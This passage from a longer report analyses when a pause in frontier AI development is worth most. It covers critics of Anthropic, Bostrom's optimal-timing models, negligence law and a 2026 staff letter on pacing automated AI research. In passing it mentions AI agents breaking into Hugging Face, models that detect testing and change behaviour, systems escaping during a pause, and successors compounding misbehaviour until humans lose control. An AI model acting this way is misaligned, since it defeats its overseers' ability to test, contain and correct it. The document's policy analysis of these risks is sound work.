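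Export controls are a little more likely to work if powerful AI is near, because China can't build its own advanced chip industry in two years. Slowing down to Hassabis's timeline, as Amodei said he would like to, would be riskier because the controls would have to hold for five to ten years, giving China much longer to learn to do without American chips. The risk of China catching up therefore counts heavily against a long pause by democracies alone, but not very heavily against a short one.

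Amodei expects AI to help cure cancer and tropical diseases, so during each year of delay, people would die who could have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.75% of the eight billion people alive. If a year of safety work lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, even without counting future generations. On Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, the year would need to remove less than a tenth of the risk.

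That sum hardly depends on how near the date is, because a year's delay means losing a year of benefits whenever it comes. The real benefits would also arrive more slowly than I assumed for the imaginary ones.

Amodei says new drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through regulatory review, a delay that people who misuse AI don't face.

Amodei also believes that developers can manage the risks. In January he wrote of his deep belief "in our ability to prevail", and pointed to better training of models' values, tools for looking inside models, monitoring, and legislation. This reason weakens most as the expected date approaches, because all of these take time. As it nears, researchers can study models that are closer to the dangerous ones, but they have less time to do it. Hassabis stated the condition at Davos, calling technical safety "a very tractable problem if we have the time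 and space". Harlan Stewart, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that Amodei predicts superhuman minds within a few years while implying that this leaves enough time for trial and error.

### Mowshowitz and Greenblatt on the January essay

Mowshowitz thought *The Adolescence of Technology* was good for newcomers and gave Amodei credit for speaking up, but complained that Amodei described a threat to everyone's life and then ruled out doing much about it. Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", and saw a path only to "a slight moderation". Mowshowitz noted that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later. In June, the Anthropic Institute proposed building that capacity, which partly answers his criticism.

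Mowshowitz endorsed several criticisms made by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt said that Amodei dismisses people who are more worried than he is as "quasi-religious" and doesn't engage with their arguments. However, Amodei applied that label to "some of the least sensible voices" and acknowledged that many others had thought about the risks soberly for years. Greenblatt also said that mild terms such as "autonomy risks" obscure how much is at stake, namely whether AI takes over.

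Greenblatt's most important criticism here is that Amodei looks only a short way ahead. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses" in a data centre but says little about what the geniuses would build next. Mowshowitz thought they would obviously build better AI. If so, anyone who forecasts powerful AI in two years should also expect far more capable AI soon afterwards, and safeguards that work on the first system may fail on the second. In June, Favaro and Clark described three possible futures. In the most extreme, AI builds its own successors, and the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound with each generation until people lose control. They wrote that one of the things they are least certain about is whether anyone solves alignment in that future.

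Stewart also accused Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should act as if alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before more significant action. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2023 passage was about how Anthropic should behave, while Amodei's was about laws that would bind everyone, including people who doubt the risks. But a month later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so the criticism applies more to the company's conduct than to Amodei's essay.

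### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a group of critics released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused it of exploiting a reputation for safety, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic AI risks, led the effort and collected more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

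The signatories agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, singled out Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants development to stop, also signed. This disagreement may be why the signatories neither ask Anthropic to pause nor mention a date. The Center's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), objected to the "disconnect" between the company's safety branding and its conduct. That objection would not apply to a rival that developed AI just as fast without warning anyone, although the rival would be no less dangerous.

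The word "quietly" is also doubtful, since Anthropic announced the change to its pledges and published its reasons. The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to judge. The testing rules Amodei proposed in June would bind Anthropic too, but a rich company can comply more easily than a small one.

Anthropic had answered a similar accusation from Coxon in September. In City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. Even if both claims are true, they do not answer the charge, because the industry's best safeguards may still be inadequate and being open about a danger does not make it acceptable to create it.

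Soares made a more careful case the next day, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was not confident that it is wrong to build a dangerous technology if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argued that anyone who takes this on has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power "to change the circumstances" that seem to require it. This duty does depend on the forecast, because a developer that expects powerful AI in two years has only two years to change those circumstances. Anthropic can point to its legislative proposals, the Institute's work on verification and Amodei's later call to slow down, but these may not amount to everything in its power.

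### Foreseeability in negligence

A published warning probably doesn't create a legal duty by itself. In American law, a company whose conduct puts people at risk of physical harm ordinarily owes them reasonable care, whether or not it has written about the risk. The warning matters as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, since liability is limited to the kinds of harm a reasonable person would have anticipated.

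The court would still have to decide what reasonable care required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if the precaution's burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Under this test, a developer that sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion accident should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to prevent it. Forecasting that transformative AI will arrive sooner can raise the estimated probability of harm from the next model, and a claimant could quote the forecast if it was published. But the claimant would also have to show that a pause would have prevented the harm, and the company would reply that a competitor would have caused it anyway.

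An older decision by the same judge is relevant to Anthropic's comparison with its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care.

Negligence law works badly for the worst cases, because courts mostly award damages after the harm, and nobody could collect them after human extinction. It may also make companies less honest if lawyers advise them to stop publishing their fears. Smaller accidents will test the law first, and Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control.

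## Models of when a pause is worth most

A developer that can pause only once must choose when. Scott Alexander's "surgical pause" would come just before dangerous AI arrives, but he offered no calculation to support that timing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) provides one in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and how long to hold back a finished system before launching it.

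### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that on an impersonal view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, but he leaves the impersonal analysis of AI timing for future work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation.

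About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die within decades. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who may get a better surgeon by waiting but may die first. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* still raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. If superintelligence added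 only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the percentage risk to stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the calculation would then favor killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only when life expectancy rises. It doesn't account for fairness or for the possibility that people value an extra year less when they already have hundreds.

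### How long to wait

If safety research is making AI less dangerous, launching later may be better than either launching now or never launching. Bostrom's second model needs four quantities. The death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk that a launch today would kill everyone is *p*₀, and safety work reduces that risk at a continuous rate *r*. The launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is then

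*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or today, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that *r* = −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.130 / 0.0243 = 1.07, and the best wait is ln 1.07 / 0.105, or about eight months. After that, another month of waiting would cost more life through ordinary deaths than it saved by making the launch safer. Other assumptions give very different answers:

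| Risk falls each year by | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense mostly when the starting risk is high and safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

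The risk remaining at the end of these waits is often high, even though most of the waits sound moderate. The formula implies launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), regardless of where it started. This threshold is 18.6% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 69% if it falls by only 1% a year. On this reasoning, a world that makes slow progress on safety should accept a much more dangerous launch than one that makes fast progress.

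Bostrom then adds refinements one at a time, and they greatly change the best wait in the case with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, the best choice is not to wait at all. If people also value each extra year less the more years they have, the best wait is 1.1 years. These results vary too much for any developer to pick a month from them, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

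### Why the pause comes late

The models so far assume that someone could launch AGI today, so they don't use forecasts of when it will arrive. Bostrom's next model divides the time before launch into Phase 1, which lasts until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2, which is any deliberate pause after that.

Bostrom expects safety research to go slowly in Phase 1, because nobody yet knows which design will matter. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly, correct it, raise its capabilities a little at a time and use it to help with the research. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% a year for the next 12 months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years and by 2% a year after that, as researchers run out of problems they know how to solve.

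Those first 3.6 months reduce the risk by 30%. In Phase 1, at 5% a year, the same reduction would take seven years. If that ratio is even roughly right, a developer should save whatever pause it can for the end.

But Bostrom doesn't derive the ratio from evidence. The experiment in which Claude agents outperformed human researchers is limited evidence that advanced systems can help make themselves safe. A more capable system might also be harder to study, if it can tell when researchers are testing it and changes its behavior.

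The forecast determines the length of Phase 1, the time until AGI is ready. The best pauses below assume that the risk falls by 5% a year during Phase 1. The starting risk is the risk of launching today.

| Years until AGI | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
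| 10 | 1 month | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

An earlier arrival makes the best pause longer, because researchers will have done less by then. It doesn't change when the pause starts, which in every case is when AGI is ready. (The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep recurring because Bostrom's assumed rate of progress drops at exactly those points.)

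If time in Phase 1 is worth so little, it can make sense to hurry through it. Bostrom also models a decision-maker who can shorten Phase 1 at will, and the forecast then often has no effect on the best launch date. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 5% a year in Phase 1, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now, whether AGI would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years. With a starting risk of 80%, it is 7.2 years from now in all three cases. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

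The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is older than most of the people whose interests the model counts, and older people are supposed to gain most from an early launch. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. That is fair for a simplified model, but "swift to harbor" is advice to go faster, and a developer could easily quote that half of the slogan without the rest.

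In another version of the model, the developer doesn't know the risk. The true risk when AGI arrives could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work reduces it by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results. In one scenario, with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, with AGI available now, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk by 1.5 points, because good results allow some earlier launches. Responding to test results in this way is close to the idea behind Anthropic's original scaling policy. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results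 change their decision.

Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Like Matthew Barnett, he worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always healthy and expect to live for decades, each new group may prefer to wait a little longer.

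Of the pauses he considers, Bostrom finds one by a front-runner with a lead "relatively attractive". It needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought it unclear who was ahead, and he put any lead at a few months. On his assumptions, even a lead that short could allow a useful pause. A pause of 3.6 months covers all of the most productive period, and one of six months reduces the risk by about a third.

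### Whose deaths count, and how soon

Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but it means that 200 million of the world's eight billion people die in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8%. Most people die old, so the death rate among people alive today starts low and rises as they age. Carlsmith noticed the discrepancy and, although he hadn't traced all of it, thought Bostrom's rate was importantly too high, and he uses 0.75% instead.

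Using 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the recommended wait from eight months to about 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6%. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive would age in the meantime, but still far longer than eight months.

Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for civilisation as a whole. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both that risk and all ordinary deaths, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He thinks safety research could achieve that reduction each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

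The same reasoning counts against waiting for something like a proof of safety. Once the risk from AI is low and hardly falling, each further year of waiting exposes the world to other dangers and reduces AI risk very little. Carlsmith doubts that AI risk always justifies a pause, however small the risk is and however slowly it is falling.

Many of the LessWrong critics objected that Bostrom leaves out future people. One of them compared the view he adopts to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying. Bostrom replied that this isn't his all-things-considered view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one, so its implications are worth working out. He added that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in distant ages. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That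 seems right, so Bostrom's results are hard to use for public policy until somebody extends the analysis to include future people.

Even modest concern for later generations makes the wait much longer. Another reader rebuilt the second model and assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait again grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live for 1,008 years instead of 1,120. If they would give up half their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

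The commenter Jan Kulveit objected that the model misdescribes what even living people want, because they also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had put off.

Some readers questioned the model's list of possible outcomes. A launch might leave most people alive but in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and the model leaves out lives that are worse than death. It also assumes that everyone would share in the new medicine. Other advances might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer pause, and he says the same of better cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He calculates how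 a fall in the death rate would change the best length of pause, but doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

### Time at every stage

Aiming for a single well-timed pause may be a mistake. Carlsmith expects trouble at every step of AI development, because each generation of AI has to be safe enough to help build the next. A developer can therefore run out of time long before superintelligence. He wants restraint to work like a scaling policy, under which developers must make a new case for safety at each stage.

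This fits current practice better than Bostrom's model does, because a system can help produce its successor before anyone releases it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but thinks his main points would also apply to a gradual process. They probably do, except that a developer would have to spread its spare time over many stages instead of saving it all for the last.

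How much research gets done in a month of pause depends on who does the research. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a pause that relies on them has to be very long if alignment is hard. AI systems could do much more in the same time if people could trust them and the pause left them enough computing power. Such systems become available only when AI is already advanced, so anyone who expects them to do most of the research has a strong reason to pause late.

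Nate Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky expect no such help. They want to stop AI development and use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith thinks most versions of this plan would take more than a decade. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, the world gains little by getting closer to superintelligence before pausing, and their case for an early pause doesn't depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

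### What one developer can do and what all can

A company that pauses alone is limited by its lead, but Carlsmith gives some reasons why it might drop out of the race anyway. It may hope to reduce the pressure on others slightly. After dropping out, it could also put more of its staff and computing power into safety research and share the results. It may also have moral reasons. It may believe that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else will, or it may want to follow the policy that it wishes everyone in its position would follow. These moral reasons would apply whether transformative AI were two years away or twenty.

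A joint pause can last much longer. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about arranging one within a single country, because a regulator can judge whether a system is safe without building any AI, just as aviation regulators certify aircraft without building them. Each company would submit its evidence in confidence and keep competing.

Rival countries would find it much harder to share a regulator. Evidence of safety may reveal how a system works, and American officials would assume that inspectors from China would pass on what they learned. The countries could agree to stop everything, which needs less evidence, but they would have no agreed way to start again. A body strong enough to enforce the rules worldwide might become dangerously powerful.

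Better algorithms limit how long even a well-enforced pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Research might slow during a pause, although AI could also speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that an international pause based on controlling chips could probably hold for a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for safety research in any case.

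These estimates suggest that a developer might manage a late pause of a few months alone, or a few years if its rivals and their governments joined in.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model can show how the date of arrival and the length of the possible late pause interact. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose the risk of deploying an advanced system starts at 20%. Until the system exists, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 0.1 a year, or just under 10% annually. During a pause after it exists, the rate is 0.5 a year, or nearly 40% annually. Each year of pause, early or late, does as much harm as adding one percentage point of risk, through lost benefits and exposure to other dangers.

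If the system arrives in *A* years and the developer then pauses for *P* years, the risk at deployment is

20% × e^(−0.1*A* − 0.5*P*).

The developer should keep pausing as long as the risk is falling by more than one percentage point a year. The risk falls at a yearly rate equal to half its current level, so the developer should stop pausing when it reaches 2%. Solving for *P* gives a best late pause of 2(ln 10 − 0.1*A*) years, which is 4.2 years if the system arrives in two years, 2.6 if it arrives in ten and 0.6 if it arrives in twenty.

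A year's delay now would allow one more year of early safety work, but this would shorten the late pause by only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. The developer would lose more time than it saved whether the system is two years away or twenty, so the forecast affects how long the late pause should be but is not a reason to stop today.

Now suppose that competitors are close behind and the developer can hold the finished system back for at most six months.

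| Years until the system exists | Best late pause with no limit | Risk after a six-month late pause | Further reduction from a year's delay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 years | 12.75% | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 2.6 years | 5.7% | 0.55 points |
| 20 | 0.6 years | 2.1% | 0.2 points |

A year's delay now gains slightly more than the one point it loses if the system is two years away, but less if it is ten years away. The gain and loss are equal at about 3.9 years. In this model, whether to pause early depends on the forecast only when a long late pause is impossible.

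The developer also has to be fairly confident in its forecast. A developer that thinks the system will take either two or ten years should delay for a year now only if it thinks two years is at least 68% likely. Amodei's statement that powerful AI "could be" one to two years away would not be enough to justify the delay.

Even where the early delay is worthwhile, extending the late pause is usually better. If the system is two years away, extending the late pause from six months to twelve would reduce the risk by 2.8 points, with a loss of half a point. A year's delay now would have less than half the benefit and twice the loss. A developer that expects the system soon would do better to spend the next two years persuading its competitors to hold back for another six months at the end.

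The model is also difficult to use in defense of an early pause by one company. If rivals are so close behind that a developer can hold its system back for only six months, it can't stop for a year now and stay ahead, so the year's pause would have to be joint. But if the developers can agree to stop together now, a defender of the early pause has to explain why they couldn't do so later, when the time would be worth more. Each company may find it harder to stop when it is about to win, for instance, or new competitors may have joined the race by then. The case for an early pause then depends on a prediction about politics as much as on when the system will arrive.

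The model omits a good deal more:

- It has one decision-maker, so it says nothing about how competitors would respond to a pause, or about the danger from their systems.
- It treats a finished system as harmless until deployment. During a late pause, someone could steal the system, it could escape, or staff could use it to build a stronger one.
- It leaves out compute overhang, which could shorten the time for testing after an early pause.
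- The rates of safety progress are fixed and known. If research on the finished system went no faster than research before it, an early year would reduce the risk by as much as a late one.
- It counts only technical safety work. Legislatures and inspectors may need several years to prepare however advanced AI is, and they can't fit that into six months at the end.
- It puts the same price on every year of pause and doesn't say whose losses that price includes, which is what Bostrom and his critics mainly disagree about.
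- It has no tests that could show the risk to be higher or lower than expected.

It also assumes that a developer that plans to pause late will do so. By then the company will have a finished product, investors waiting for a return and competitors a few months behind. A developer that has never paused for any length of time gives outsiders little reason to believe it will start then, and if they are right to doubt it, they should set the length of the late pause to zero in their calculations.

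## The 2026 letter from laboratory staff and the dispute over how near automated AI research is

Competitors can hold back together at the last moment only if they have a way to agree and to check that everyone complies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build one because they were worried that AI might soon do AI research without people. The companies and outside forecasters disagree widely about how soon this will happen, and Google gave two different answers within two months.

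### The letter

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff supplied 533, OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, as well as some recruiters and sales staff. The total later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

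The letter has many signatures for a petition, but they come from a small share of the workforce. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Well-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed, which Mowshowitz thought conspicuous.

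The statement is a few sentences long. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". They added that nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, and that there is a real risk of capabilities racing "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

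That forecast has no date or probability, and the signatories attribute it to their employers and don't vouch for it themselves. It also concerns automated AI research, which is a narrower milestone than AGI. A system could design and run machine-learning experiments without being any good at law or medicine, so automated research could arrive well before AGI.

Automated AI research could also make forecasts of AGI badly wrong. Suppose a developer expects AGI in six years if progress continues at its present rate. If AI takes over the research after two years and then works four times as fast, the remaining four years of progress take one year, and AGI arrives in three years. The developer loses half its preparation time, mostly at the end, when a pause would be most useful.

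### Why the signatories did not ask for a pause

The signatories could not have agreed on a pause. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Another OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping altogether. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and reported that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one.

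People with very different forecasts can sensibly support that. Suppose the tools cost 1 unit to build and would prevent a loss of 50 if the world turned out to need them. They are worth building if the chance of needing them is more than 2%. If a pause now would prevent the same loss but cost 10, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20%. Two people who put the chance at 5% and 15% should therefore both sign this letter, but not one that calls for a pause.

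Several signatories also thought a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, warned that a slowdown "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". Brandon Houghton of OpenAI said that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced work into private systems that no outsider can examine.

But preparing without slowing down works only if the preparation finishes in time, and the Anthropic Institute's offer had the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, states the company's aim of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 20 months after the letter. The statement does not estimate how long the tools would take to build.

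Nate Soares thought the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He objected to its opening, which describes a dramatically better future as "not guaranteed". He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it without waiting to learn when it was likely to fall. Soares is right that a large enough risk makes the date irrelevant. The comparison is a weaker guide to what one company should do, because a company that pauses may encourage a rival to build something more dangerous, and closing a bridge has no similar effect.

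Mowshowitz supported the letter. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, he opposed a general pause as premature, but he wanted the law to make an individual company stop training if it could not meet safety and testing requirements. After the breach, he thought OpenAI might have to halt to fix its problems. That judgment was about how safe OpenAI's systems were, and would be the same if automated research were ten years away.

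### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Suppose there are two companies. If only one races, it gains 6 and the other loses 4. If both race, each gains 2. Each company that races also adds three percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100.

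| | The other races | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You race** | −4 | 3 |
| **You hold back** | −7 | 0 |

A company gains 3 by racing whatever its rival does, so both companies race and end up with −4 when they could have had 0. In the races that Grace and Carlsmith described, each side did best to copy the other, so a company that trusted its rival to hold back would hold back too. Trust is not enough here, because a company that expects its rival to keep a promise still gains by breaking its own. Someone has to enforce the agreement, which is a good reason to go to a government.

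The signatories describe more than one game. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in America and China can see that everyone else also wants to slow down. His claim holds for Carlsmith's race but not for the one in the table. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic took the stricter view that "we can't do this unless everyone does".

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that the situation was a prisoner's dilemma. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he argued that it had become so dangerous that doing capabilities research at a leading laboratory was irrational for anyone, and that if one company stopped, others could stop more easily. He added that this depends on how dangerous things are, which is consistent with the table. If each racing company adds more than six percentage points of risk instead of three, holding back is better whatever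 the other company does. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree with Irving but was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

The figure of 100 also covers only each company's own loss from a catastrophe, and most of the victims would be other people. If a company gave their losses enough weight that a catastrophe counted as 1,000, it should hold back once its own contribution to the risk passed 0.6 points. The prisoner's dilemma explains why a self-interested company keeps racing, but it does not morally excuse the company. That would take a separate argument, which Anthropic makes in its scaling policy, that stopping alone would increase the danger to everyone.

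Companies have a practical reason for not simply making a pact among themselves, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google both mentioned antitrust rules as an obstacle. Samuel Hammond, who thinks the companies really are in a prisoner's dilemma, proposed using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them some protection from antitrust claims. An industry body could then pay for independent testing and enforce coordinated delays. Hammond would leave China until later. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought China was the harder part, and that coordination between American companies might be fairly straightforward.

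### Three claims in one letter

Critics accused the signatories of advertising their products or trying to capture the regulators. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, an account of why he signed, the Google engineer O'Callahan (2026) replied that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people allege ulterior motives partly because they find it disturbing to think the signatories mean what they say. He may well be right, but the signatories could be sincere and still be wrong about how fast their field is moving.

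In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, divided the letter's argument into three claims: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. The institute observed in its longer report that the letter gives no specific justification for any of them.

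They found the first claim uncertain but supported by data, and the second plausible but hard to measure. Faster progress would leave less time to prepare for dangers that were coming anyway, such as AI-designed viruses, which take a long time to build defences against. Automation would also reduce human oversight. Companies already use their best models for weeks or months before the public can, and faster progress would widen that gap and give the companies more power. These arguments depend on automation speeding up progress a great deal. It might only keep progress at its current rate if computing power runs short or new ideas become harder to find.

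Fist and Khan objected mainly to the third claim, because "pacing" could mean almost anything. They proposed to define it in two steps. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set measurable thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would then give it incentives to move staff and computing power into safety research or into putting existing AI to use. This proposal also relies on capability thresholds and, like the conditional pause that Karnofsky supported, could appeal to people who disagree about how soon automation will come.

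Fist and Khan also argued that a slowdown could happen even without a plan. If automated research goes wrong, they said, frightened politicians may turn to crude measures, such as a proposed ban on data centres. That gives even people who dislike pacing a reason to help design it.

Fist, Khan and colleagues followed with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, whose proposals are meant to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small. They include at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre and construction of a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. Other proposals would extend America's lead in AI through tighter chip controls and more electricity. A country with a longer lead can pause for longer, so these proposals need not contradict the rest. One reader thought they did, because extending the lead presumably means speeding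 up the work that the authors want to be able to slow. Stricter chip controls might also make China less willing to cooperate on a joint pause.

Mowshowitz thought that the letter's opponents and its signatories often want much the same speed. In his view, opponents want AI to go fast by historical standards, and most signatories would be happy with that. The signatories are trying to avoid something far faster, which their opponents don't believe will happen. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". If that is what pacing means, a company with a duty to slow down may not have to do so yet, and whether it will have to soon depends on how close automated research is.

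### How the companies measure it

One common measure is the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Fist and Khan put the doubling time at seven months, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that it had shortened to about four. Going from the 12-hour tasks of spring 2026 to a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, takes 3.8 doublings. AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 if each doubling takes four months, and in mid-2028 if each takes seven. METR extrapolated from such trends in a simple model and estimated that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

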